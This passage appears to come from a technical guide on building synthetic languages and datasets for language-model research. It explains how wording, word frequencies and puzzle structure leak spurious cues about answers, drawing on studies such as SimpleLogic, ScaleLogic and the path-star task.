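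Howe and Wingate then gave each format its own set of tokens, which prevented the model from sharing anything between formats. Accuracy on the biographies was 51.5%, so the formats had been interfering with each other in the ordinary model. Larger models with spare capacity may not have this interference. For a small model, it is worth training a version on a single format to see whether adding formats lowers recall.

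### When the wording goes with the topic

Varied wording creates a new cue if the wording depends on the topic. This happens easily when a researcher writes one set of templates for places and another for people. Shaib and colleagues linked wording to topic on purpose in the data they used to fine-tune OLMo 2 models, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern.

The 21,606 examples came from Wikipedia facts of 17 types, in four domains (places, people, organizations and creative works). Each sentence pattern was a fixed sequence of parts of speech. One sentence for countries was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The pattern for genres included an aside between dashes, as in "X — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with Y". The wording was vague so that no single word revealed the topic.

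The test moved facts to another type's pattern, replaced key words with synonyms, opposites or random words, or paraphrased the whole sentence. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-following versions.

| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact's own pattern | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| The same pattern with synonyms | 91% | 91% | 93% |
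| The same pattern with opposites | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| A paraphrase with a new structure | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| The pattern of another type of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

The larger models did better on paraphrases, but size didn't help when a fact appeared in another type's pattern. Swapping in synonyms or opposites affected accuracy much less than changing the structure, although swapping in random words lowered it to 13–24%.

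This may not have been a mistake on the models' part. The sentences are so vague that only the pattern indicates which fact is meant. Paris has an "established relationship" with France, but also with Europe and with its mayor. A model that reads one pattern as a request for a country and another as a request for a genre has learned an association that is consistent in the data. The experiment shows that models readily use sentence patterns to identify a topic, but testing whether they would rely on a pattern over an explicit word such as "country" would require sentences that contain both.

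Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained. One task was to judge whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral, using instruction templates from a public training collection. For each tweet, they grouped the templates by whether a model had answered correctly with them, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. After the change, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters got 85% right with the templates that had worked before and 48% with those that had failed. GPT-4o got 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick got 33% with both.

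This way of forming the groups could produce a gap by itself. A model that misjudges a tweet with one template will often misjudge it again after a small change of wording, whatever caused the first error. Shaib and colleagues also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on this collection, and they didn't test reasoning models. The fine-tuning experiment, where they controlled the patterns, is much stronger evidence.

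### Choosing and withholding surface forms

A generator can avoid these connections by choosing the surface form last, after the topic and the answer. Every form must work for every topic, because a form tied to particular topics can reveal the answer indirectly, even if the generator doesn't use the answer to choose the form.

Suppose the three-place language has texts about roads and texts about ferries. Form 1 is "There is a road from Tavmor to Ondrel" and form 2 is "Ondrel can be reached from Tavmor by road", with "ferry" replacing "road" in the ferry texts. The answer is yes in 300 of the 400 road texts and 100 of the 400 ferry texts, which is half of the 800 texts overall. The table compares two generators. One uses form 1 for 80% of the road texts and 20% of the ferry texts, and the other uses it for half of each.

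| Texts | Total | Form 1, tied to topic | Form 1, independent of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, yes | 300 | 240 | 150 |
| Road, no | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Ferry, yes | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Ferry, no | 300 | 60 | 150 |
| Share of form 1 texts with the answer yes | | 260 of 400 (65%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The first generator chooses forms without using the answer, yet form 1 predicts the answer 65% of the time. In the second, form 1 doesn't help predict the answer, but the words "road" and "ferry" still do, so the researcher has to balance the topics separately.

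Assigning the forms in equal numbers within each row of the table and then shuffling them works best. If the program instead picks between two forms with equal probability for each text, form 1 will typically appear 45 to 55 times in a table row of 100 texts, which leaves a weak cue in a small dataset. When a text contains several statements, the program should choose the form of each one separately, and the choice should not depend on whether that link is part of the route. The same applies to the form of the question.

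A researcher can test whether a model has separated the facts from the wording by withholding some combinations of the two from training, as Zucchet and colleagues and Behnia and colleagues did. The choice of combinations to withhold must also be independent of the answer. The three-place language has 64 maps, 40 with the answer "yes" and 24 with the answer "no". With four forms, the generator can assign each map one form that it never uses for that map in training. If it spreads these assignments evenly within each answer, each form is missing from 10 "yes" maps and 6 "no" maps. Each form then appears with 48 maps, of which 30 (62.5%) are "yes", the same share as in the full set. If form 1 were instead missing from 16 maps, all of them "yes", its share would fall to 24 out of 48, and "no" would be more likely with form 1 than it is overall.

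A harder test withholds a form from training completely. This is reasonable for a natural-language model, which has already learned the words. A model trained from scratch can't be expected to interpret "lies at the end of" if those words never appeared in its training texts, so the new form should combine familiar parts in a new way. In the small grammar, for example, the training texts could include "lane" and "goes" but never "A lane goes". Accuracy on withheld combinations and on entirely new forms should be reported separately, because a model can pass the first test and fail the second.

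## Controlling the vocabulary so that no word predicts the answer

A generator can choose names and surface forms without regard to the answer and still produce a dataset in which some words occur mostly with "yes" and others mostly with "no". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict standard for such cases, under which no single word may carry any information about the answer. If |Y| is the number of possible answers, then for every word and every answer y

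p(y | word) = 1/|Y|

With yes/no questions, half of the texts containing any given word should have the answer "yes". Gardner and colleagues apply this standard even to movie reviews, where "amazing" usually goes with praise, because a reader who understands English must also handle negation and sarcasm. The standard suits a synthetic language better, because the researcher decides what each word means, whereas in English "amazing" is arguably real evidence of praise.

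The formula assumes that all answers are equally common. In the three-place language, 40 of the 64 maps have the answer "yes", so a word unrelated to the answer would appear with "yes" 62.5% of the time. The researcher can balance the answers first or compare each word's rate of "yes" answers with 62.5% instead of 50%.

### How a small bias becomes a cue

Gardner and colleagues explain such cues with a simple model of data collection. Someone draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a certain word appears with the answer "no", this person discards the example with probability r and draws another. All the "yes" examples with the word survive, but only a share 1 − r of the "no" examples, so

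p(yes | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

The word appears with "yes" 52.6% of the time if r is 0.1 and 66.7% of the time if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the share settles at 1/(2 − r) instead of one half.

Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results look similar, not that people actually work like this, but a generator can. Suppose the program for the three-place language discards every text over a limit on tokens. Texts with many links are longer and more often have the answer "yes". If the tokenizer splits a name into many pieces, more of the long texts containing that name exceed the limit and are discarded. The name then becomes a cue for "no" in the texts that remain, although the program chose it at random.

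### Testing each word

To find such words, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of texts containing the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given answer, and p₀ = 1/|Y| is the share expected without bias. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation.

Suppose a word appears in 400 texts, 230 of them with the answer "yes". Then p̂ = 0.575, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z = 0.075/0.025 = 3.0. For a single word chosen in advance, this would be strong evidence of bias, since chance produces so large a deviation only about 0.3% of the time. But a researcher who tests 150 words should expect to find at least one deviation this large in about a third of unbiased datasets, if the words vary independently. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the overall error rate among the tests. At an overall level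 of 5%, each word is tested at 0.05/150, which puts the threshold at about 3.6, so this word passes. (Gardner and colleagues look for bias in one direction only, which would lower the threshold to 3.4, still above 3.0.)

Passing doesn't prove that the word is uninformative. The word would also have passed with 235 "yes" texts out of 400. A model that answers "yes" whenever it sees the word will be right on 57.5% of these texts, whether the imbalance came from bias or chance. If it came from chance, the cue won't help on newly generated texts, but training may still have taught the model to use it. The test also checks only one word at a time, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example in which every word is balanced but each pair of words determines the answer.

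A word can also fail the test because of a very small imbalance. With r = 0.02, a word appears with "yes" 50.5% of the time. The expected z is 0.2 in 400 texts but 4 in 160,000. Researchers should therefore report the size of the largest imbalance as well as the number of words that fail.

In natural data, many words are associated with particular answers. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. They found significant imbalances in how often words such as "for", "to" and "there" appeared with each answer. Earlier studies had missed these words because they looked for the strongest associations. To see whether models learn these weaker cues, they gave single words to a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, that other researchers had fine-tuned on SNLI. The 50 words with the strongest evidence for an answer raised its probability by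 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 words with the weakest. Because the inputs were single words, this test shows which answer the model favors for a word, but not how often that word changes its answer to a full sentence.

### Making the counts exactly equal

A generator can make the counts equal, so its author doesn't have to rely on a significance test. One way is to write texts in pairs that contain the same words but have opposite answers. In 30 of the 64 three-place maps, a traveler can get from A to B or from B to A, but not both. For each of these maps, the generator can write the same statements twice, asking about the journey from Tavmor to Pelisk in one text and from Pelisk to Tavmor in the other. Every word then appears equally often with "yes" and "no", so z is zero for every word.

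The researcher must keep the two texts together when splitting the data into training and test sets, or the counts will become unequal again. Gardner and colleagues saw something similar in a set of movie reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. The edited reviews alone were as unbalanced as the originals. If a word goes with praise 70% of the time in the originals, and stays in the text while the verdict always flips, it goes with praise 30% of the time in the edited reviews, so it is balanced only when both versions are included.

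In the three-place language, pairing prevents any single word from revealing the answer, but it also makes the maps less varied. The other 34 maps give the same answer in both directions, so pairing excludes them, and every remaining "no" text describes a map with a route in the opposite direction.

### Keeping classes of words independent

Many synthetic languages have no yes/no question, and the model simply has to predict missing words. Any word that makes another more likely is then a potential cue, so the researcher needs to control how often words occur together. Two classes of words are independent if

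P(both appear) = P(first appears) × P(second appears)

*Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* builds a language around this condition. Besides the fillers, it has four classes of 20 tokens, called A, B, M and N. A and B tokens form two patterns, BAA and ABA. Under the hidden rule, M tokens go with BAA and N tokens with ABA. Both patterns contain two A tokens and one B token, so a model can't predict M or N just from which A and B tokens are present and has to use their order.

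The generator first writes every possible combination of a pattern with its M or N token, each in a sequence of seven tokens. That makes 2 × 20⁴ = 320,000 sequences. In these, M and N never occur together, so a model could learn that one rules out the other without learning anything about the patterns. To offset this, the generator adds 480,000 sequences without patterns:

| Type of sequence | Share of all sequences |
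|---|---|
| BAA with an M token | 20% |
| ABA with an N token | 20% |
| M and N tokens together, no pattern | 16% |
| M token only, no pattern | 4% |
| N token only, no pattern | 4% |
| Fillers only | 36% |

M appears in 20% + 16% + 4% = 40% of the sequences, and so does N. They appear together in 16%, which is 0.40 × 0.40, so they occur independently.

The calculation leaves one difference between the classes. No sequence contains two M tokens or two N tokens, but 16% contain one of each. A model could therefore sort the tokens into two groups by noticing which ones never occur together, without using the patterns. To guard against this, the experiment includes a control language in which every BAA becomes ABA, so M and N go with the same pattern, but the sequences without patterns are built in the same way. The model trained on the main language separated M from N in its internal representations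 after 39,200 steps. The model trained on the control language didn't separate them in 1.5 million steps, although the difference in co-occurrence was still there, so the patterns must have caused the separation, not the leftover cue. A control language is useful even when the arithmetic looks right, because it can also catch cues that the researcher never thought of.

### How many words to use

With too few words, a model can memorize what each one does. In the original training data for SCAN's "jump" test, only three other verbs appear in combination. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added new verbs that follow the same rules, such as "swim" and "clap", and removed other examples so that the training set didn't grow. "Jump" still appeared only once, on its own. Ordinary transformers and recurrent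 networks, which had scored near zero, now scored almost perfectly. With 100 example verbs and ten withheld ones, the best transformer got 94.5% of the test commands right.

The networks had therefore failed on the original SCAN at least partly because three verbs were too few for them to learn to treat verbs as a class. As the number of verbs grew, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the others. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. When the second phase updated all the parameters, the model generalized very poorly. When it updated only the embeddings and the output layer, the model was nearly perfect. The rule the model had learned from 50 verbs also worked for "jump", but training all the parameters on the original data destroyed it.

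Adding words can also leave too few examples of each. In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) compared training sets of equal size but different vocabulary sizes. On a SCAN test that withholds the phrase "around right", a larger vocabulary raised accuracy from 73% to 96%. On GeoQuery, the set of human-written questions about geography, accuracy fell from 45.9% to 43.6%. When the dataset grew along with the vocabulary, accuracy rose to 99% on SCAN and 47.9% on GeoQuery.

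For some rules, the data needed grows much faster than the vocabulary. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, found that for tasks that chain two steps, it grows at least with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the vocabulary requires at least about four times as much data. SCAN probably differs because its verbs are interchangeable, so each new verb is further evidence for the same rule. In the two-step tasks, a fact about one token may give no information about another.

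The names in the three-place language are interchangeable, like SCAN's verbs, so using a few hundred of them should help as long as each appears in many texts and in every position.

### Equal or natural frequencies

In natural languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the word of rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, with α close to 1, so the second most common word is about half as frequent as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as frequent. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses a refined version of the law for its synthetic languages, replacing r with r + 2.7, which brings the frequencies of the top few words closer together.

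Natural word frequencies make cues harder to control. Suppose 150 words appear 60,000 times in total, each at most once per text. The table shows how unevenly a word must be distributed across the answers to fail the test at a threshold of 3.6.

| Word | Texts containing it | Share of "yes" needed to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any word, equal frequencies | 400 | 59% |
| Most common, Zipfian | 10,700 | 52% |
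| Tenth most common, Zipfian | 1,070 | 55% |
| Rarest, Zipfian | 72 | 71% |

Chance imbalances are largest among the rare words, where the test is least able to detect a real bias. Pairing the texts solves this for yes/no questions, because a word can be common and still appear equally often with both answers. Pairing doesn't help when the answer is itself a word. A model that always gives the most common of 150 names is right 18% of the time if the names have Zipfian frequencies, and 0.7% of the time if they are equally frequent.

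#### Effects on learning from context

Word frequencies also affect whether a model memorizes what words mean or infers it from the surrounding text. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro et al., 2022) studied this with handwritten characters instead of words. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, and the transformer had to label a ninth. Labels stayed the same throughout training, so the model could either memorize them or, if the character had already appeared in the sequence, copy its label from there. One test used new characters with arbitrary labels, which the model could only get from the sequence. Another used characters from training that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, so the model had to remember their labels.

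With 12,800 equally common characters, the model learned to use the sequence but memorized nothing. With very unequal frequencies, it memorized the common characters and lost the ability to use the sequence. At α = 1 it did both, though it never memorized the rare characters. Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ in other training setups. The model also learned to use the sequence only when there were many characters and the same character appeared several times in a sequence.

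A language with fixed names therefore encourages learning from context if it has many names, all about equally common, that recur within a text. *Dual Process Learning* found that some words must also be ambiguous. Its model had to tell nouns from adjectives in a language of 10,000 words. Position in the sentence always gave the answer, but the model learned to use it only if some words could be either, as 10% could in the main experiments. With strongly unequal frequencies, the model handled rare words poorly. Even with equal frequencies, it lost its early ability to handle new tokens, so a test with unseen names is still needed.

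#### When unequal frequencies help

Models sometimes learn better when frequencies are unequal. *The Power of Power Law* (2026) trained models on multi-step arithmetic problems, such as 2 × 3 + 1 − 4, treating each operation ("× 3", "+ 1") as a separate skill. Training on some skills far more often than others gave better results than training on all of them equally often, even when the test used them equally. The paper also proves, for a simplified task, that unequal frequencies greatly reduce the data needed.

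Patel and colleagues found that performance depends on how unevenly the examples are distributed across verbs. Their models did well when the number of examples per verb rose steadily from one verb to the next. They did poorly when 10% of the verbs had 500 combined examples each, 30% had ten and the remaining 60% had one. A verb with a single example seems to add almost nothing, so the number of verbs with enough examples matters, not the total number in the vocabulary.

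Vocabulary may affect how well a model learns word order. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small models on speeches in ten European languages and on versions with the words rearranged. They rearranged all sentences of the same length in the same way, so the new order was fixed for each length but could be very irregular. More irregular orders were harder to predict in every language. The effect didn't differ significantly between languages with free word order, such as Czech, and those with stricter word order, such as English.

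Vocabulary statistics were more informative. They included the share of the text taken up by the most common words, the number of different words, and the average length of words and sentences. Mayer Martins and colleagues predicted how hard each language would be using the other nine. At a given level of rearrangement, the predictions explained 79% of the differences between languages on average. This is an association among ten languages, so it doesn't prove that changing a vocabulary would change how easily a model learns word order, but it is a good reason to use the same words at the same frequencies in synthetic languages meant to differ only in grammar.

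#### Choosing between them

Uniform word frequencies remove cues but make the language less like natural text, so a model may learn from it differently. Zipfian frequencies restore only one of the missing properties. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that randomly produced strings also have Zipf-like frequencies, and *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) finds them in meaningless sequences generated by simple grid-based programs.

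For the three-place language, equal frequencies are the better default because its names are supposed to carry no information. The researcher can then train a second model on a version with Zipfian names and the same paired texts. If only the first model learns to find routes, it probably needed many examples of every name. If both learn, the result doesn't depend on the unnaturally equal frequencies.

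## Cues in the structure that balancing leaves behind

Even if every word appears equally often with "yes" and "no", the number and arrangement of the facts in a text can still predict the answer. Removing one of these cues can leave another that predicts the answer just as well, or can make a remaining cue stronger.

### Balancing the number of links

Suppose the generator for the three-place language picks a number of links from 1 to 5 with equal probability, then picks that many of the six possible links at random. The table shows how often the resulting answer is "yes".

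| Number of links | Possible maps | Maps with the answer "yes" | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

A model that answers "no" for one or two links and "yes" for three or more is right 79% of the time without following any links. Always answering "yes" would give 62%.

Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" texts at each link count makes the count useless for predicting the answer, but another cue remains. Six of the two-link maps have the answer "yes" and nine have the answer "no", so the generator uses each "yes" map more often. All six "yes" maps have a link leaving A, but only three of the nine "no" maps do. A model that answers "yes" whenever a link leaves A, and "no" otherwise, gets all the "yes" texts and two thirds of the "no" texts right, or 83% overall.

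The researcher could then drop the six "no" maps in which nothing leaves A. That removes the second cue but makes a third one, whether any link arrives at B, perfectly reliable. The three remaining "no" maps all have a link from A to C, so their other link can't arrive at B without creating a route. Every "yes" map has a link arriving at B. Checking for such a link gave the right answer 83% of the time before this step and gives it 100% of the time afterwards.

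No choice of three-place maps can defeat both endpoint checks at once, so the language needs a fourth place. But larger languages have many more structural cues.

### SimpleLogic

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied such cues in SimpleLogic, a language of logic puzzles. The model tested was BERT, so its scores are out of date, but most of the cues found are in the puzzles themselves and would be available to any model.

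Each puzzle gives some facts about Alice and some rules, then asks whether another fact follows. For example, if Alice is tender, and the rules are "If tender, then homely" and "If homely, then proud", then Alice is proud. A rule has one to three conditions, which must all hold, and there is no negation. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has up to four times as many rules as adjectives. The adjectives' usual meanings don't matter. The depth of a "yes" puzzle is the number of steps in its shortest proof, and the depth of a "no" puzzle is how far one has to search before every possible proof fails. Depths range from 0 to 6.

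#### BERT could represent the solution

Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can solve these puzzles, by working out suitable parameters by hand. The first layer converts each rule into a list of numbers, with places for three conditions and a conclusion. It fills any unused places with conditions that are always true. In each later layer, attention checks whether the model has already proved each condition. A proved condition gets a value between 0.8 and 1, and an unproved one gets at most 0.2. The three values add up to at least 2.4 if all the conditions are proved, and to at most 2.2 otherwise. The layer marks the conclusion as proved only if the total is at least 2.4.

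Each of these layers carries out one step of deduction, so a BERT with n layers can solve every puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps. Zhang and colleagues built the standard version with these parameters, and it solved every puzzle up to depth 10. So if a trained BERT fails, it is because training didn't find such parameters.

#### Two ways to draw the same puzzles

Drawing evenly from all possible puzzles would give a poor training set, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. Rule-Priority picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then computes the answer. Label-Priority first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then writes rules and facts that agree with those choices. Answers follow from the facts and rules in the same way under both methods, so a model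 trained on puzzles from one can be tested on the differently distributed puzzles from the other.

They generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, 80,000 per depth, and trained one BERT on each set. The table shows accuracy (%) by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
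| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

At depth 6, the model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles fell from 95.5% to 57.3% when tested on Label-Priority puzzles. The model trained on Label-Priority got 99.0% on those puzzles, so they weren't too hard for BERT. That model did worst on Rule-Priority puzzles at depth 2 and improved as the puzzles got deeper. This would be strange for a model that chains rules together, because longer chains leave more room for mistakes.

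Training on both methods didn't solve the problem. At depth 6, the resulting model got 95.6% on new puzzles from the mixture but only 55.2% on a variant of Label-Priority that tends to produce more alternative proofs.

#### Removing the rule count

Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "yes", whichever method produces them. Among Rule-Priority puzzles, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The exact relation between the number of rules and the answer differs between the two methods, so a model that learns it from one will misjudge puzzles from the other.

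Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this cue from the Rule-Priority data by discarding puzzles until "yes" and "no" were equally common at each rule count. Discarding alone would have left 339 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, so puzzles with few rules would have dominated the set. To keep the set's original size and spread of rule counts, they had to generate ten times as many puzzles, 5.6 million in all. Even then, they balanced only the puzzles with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the total. Balancing those with up to 110 rules would have required generating more than a hundred times the original number.

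| Trained on | Rule-Priority, depth 6 | Balanced version, depth 6 | Label-Priority, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced version | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first model did 7.2 points worse on the balanced puzzles than on the original ones. The second model also did worse, by 2.6 points, although its training data had hardly any rule-count cue, so the balanced puzzles are probably somewhat harder. Zhang and colleagues say the first model's drop can only mean that it was using the rule count, but that probably explains only the part of the drop that isn't due to difficulty. Balancing also raised accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles by 10.8 points to 68.1%, still far below the 99.0% that BERT can reach on them.

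#### Why they couldn't remove all the cues together

The number of facts and the average number of adjectives in a fact or rule also predict the answer, the latter because a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply. Removing several such cues together quickly increases the number of puzzles that a generator has to produce. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with certain features have the answer "yes", with p above one half. To collect N puzzles with those features, half of them "no", the generator has to produce N/(2(1 − p)) of them, and it discards more as p approaches 1.

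| Features of the puzzle | Share of "yes" | Puzzles needed, as a multiple of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, average of 2.65–2.75 adjectives | 97.5% | 20 |
| 15 facts, average of 2.65–2.75 adjectives, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These multiples are minimums, because other combinations of values may be even more one-sided. There are also countless other features, some too complicated for anyone to think of. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing them all is infeasible. That holds for their procedure, which generates puzzles at random and discards most of them, but a generator can instead build matching "yes" and "no" puzzles on purpose.

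### Balancing too little and balancing too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky showed that balancing every word can still leave pairs of words that determine the answer, and they make a more general case against balancing. They imagine four training reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word is balanced, but a model can memorize the four pairs. It will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the same problem arises with groups of three or more.

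Balancing everything doesn't work either. Suppose the answer is 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they match. Neither digit alone predicts the answer, so all the information is in the pair, and balancing the pairs removes it. In general, if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, a model can learn nothing from it about the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a less drastic example, in which they balance the pairs by adding a copy of each one with an asterisk in front and the opposite answer. If the asterisk counts as part of the input, a model can learn that it reverses the answer, so the information is now in groups of three instead of pairs.

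They also argue against removing all these associations. Someone who asks about the president of the United States usually means the current one, and people are usually happy to receive a gift. A model needs such default assumptions because most texts leave out much of their context. Balancing the data to remove them would prevent a few errors but also lose useful knowledge.

This last argument is weak for a synthetic language. Tavmor has no usual meaning outside the text, so a model loses nothing when the name stops predicting the answer. The warning about balancing too little still applies fully, as the two-link maps show, but the warning about balancing too much applies only to the hidden rule. A link from A to B, or a link from A to C together with one from C to B, must keep predicting "yes", or the model has nothing to learn. The researcher wrote that rule and so knows which patterns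 not to balance.

#### Building matched examples

Instead of discarding maps, the generator can write them in pairs that differ only in what the hidden rule depends on. With six places, it can draw two chains and swap their ends:

| Answer to "Can a traveler get from A to B?" | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A to C, C to B | E to D, D to F |
| No | A to C, C to F | E to D, D to B |

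Both maps have four links, and every place has the same number of links arriving and leaving, so neither counting links nor checking the two endpoints can separate the maps. But a model that ignores the direction of the links would still get both right, so the set also needs maps where a link on the way from A to B points the wrong way. Matching is easy, but the researcher still has to think of each cue.

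Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, use matching in ScaleLogic, a generator of logic puzzles. The model gets a list of facts and rules and has to pick the one conclusion that follows from them. For each option, the program works backwards from the conclusion, adding the statements needed to prove it until the proof reaches a set depth. It leaves one proof intact and breaks each of the others by removing a single fact or rule, or by changing "is" to "is not" in it. Each proof uses its own invented words, so there is no other way to reach its conclusion. The program picks the statement to break at random, so the model can't use its position in the proof as a cue.

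Right and wrong options thus have almost the same structure behind them. The broken proof is slightly shorter because a statement was removed, but a model could detect this only by working out which statements belong together. *RobustLR* (2022) took a more limited approach to similar puzzles. Its generator uses negation to control the shares of true and false answers exactly, and discards sets of facts and rules that give a skewed share of "unknown" answers.

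Wang and colleagues trained language models on ScaleLogic using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof depth. The exponent was 1.05 with only "if-then" rules, so doubling the depth took about twice as much training. Adding "and", "or", "not" and "for all" raised it to 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as much. The models could therefore learn deep proofs in this range even without the cues that made SimpleLogic easy. However, accuracy was measured on puzzles from the same generator, so the models may have relied on some other cue that all the puzzles share.

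### A shortcut created by the training method

A model can also find a shortcut in the answer it is learning to write. Next-token training uses teacher-forcing, which means the model is given all the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token of the answer. If those earlier tokens make the later ones easy to guess, the model can learn to predict most of the answer without solving the problem.

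Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding task to show this. Each map is a star with several separate arms leading out from a central place. The model is given the links in random order, followed by the center and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to work out which arm ends at the goal. Every later place on the path is reached by the only outward link from the place before it, so during training, when the model is given the correct previous place, it can look up the next one.

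Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary movements. Like copying in the algebra sequences, it needs only a search through the text. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the search works on every training example.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 maps. On maps with d arms, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, the same as picking an arm at random, even though the test maps had the same shape as the training maps. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, because they had learned to look up each next step but had learned nothing about choosing an arm.

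Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the first step is too little to learn search from, though in principle it could still teach it. To find the right arm, the model can trace the path back from the goal, but a single error usually makes the result useless. Ten candidate operations for each of five steps give 100,000 combinations, and the training penalty doesn't fall when only some of the steps are right. The model could have learned those steps one by one from the later places on the path, but the look-up has already made those places easy to predict.

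Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the center, even small ones trained from scratch learned the task, because every step was then a look-up. When the researchers replaced the visible part of the answer with a meaningless token, the models often failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier maps they learned to find the path. Their accuracy improved first on the places nearest the goal, which suggests that they were working backwards.

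A yes/no question, as in the three-place language, avoids this shortcut because the answer has no earlier part for the model to look at. If the answer had to be the route instead, the model could often look up the last step.

#### Is the shortcut to blame?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) had models predict only the first step, so there were no later steps to look up. The models still failed in all 11 runs at each number of arms from two to five. The look-up therefore doesn't directly stop a model from learning the first step. This is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, in which the look-up does harm because the model misses what it could have learned from the later steps, but it leaves open why the first step is so hard to learn alone.

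Accidental patterns were part of the reason. There are so many possible maps that a model almost never saw the same one with two different goals, so it could memorize links between the first step and unrelated places. After Frydenlund added copies of each map with other goals, a larger model that reads text in both directions solved the task in 91–100% of runs. Ordinary language models, which read only left to right, still failed.

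Models succeeded when Frydenlund made the task easier by putting the question first and keeping the links of each arm together and in order. But Frydenlund later pointed out that this success proves little. In that format, the correct first step always comes at a fixed distance before the goal in the list of links, so a model can find it by position.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got ordinary left-to-right models to learn the task with next-token training. One method hid or replaced some of the answer tokens during training. Another let the question name any place on the arm as the goal, not only the last one. The look-up still worked with the second method, so blocking it can't be necessary. But some goals were now only a link or two from the center, so the models could learn to trace back one link, then two, and so on. Mixing maps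 of different sizes helped for the same reason.

These results limit what one can conclude from the original failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan had suggested that next-token training might cause similar problems in tasks such as writing stories. Frydenlund considers this unlikely, because such small changes make the task learnable. However, all of these methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and their success also depended on other settings. With the original settings, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs. The clearest lesson for language designers is to include easy versions of a problem in training, because a model may not be able to learn from hard ones alone, even if the hidden rule is simple.

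#### Predicting further ahead

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed the training task so that models learn to predict several upcoming tokens at once. The trained models still write one token at a time. At the center of the star, a model in training must predict the second step before it has seen the first, so it can't use the first to look up the second. On stars with two arms, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy with any amount of data, while training to predict two tokens ahead reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

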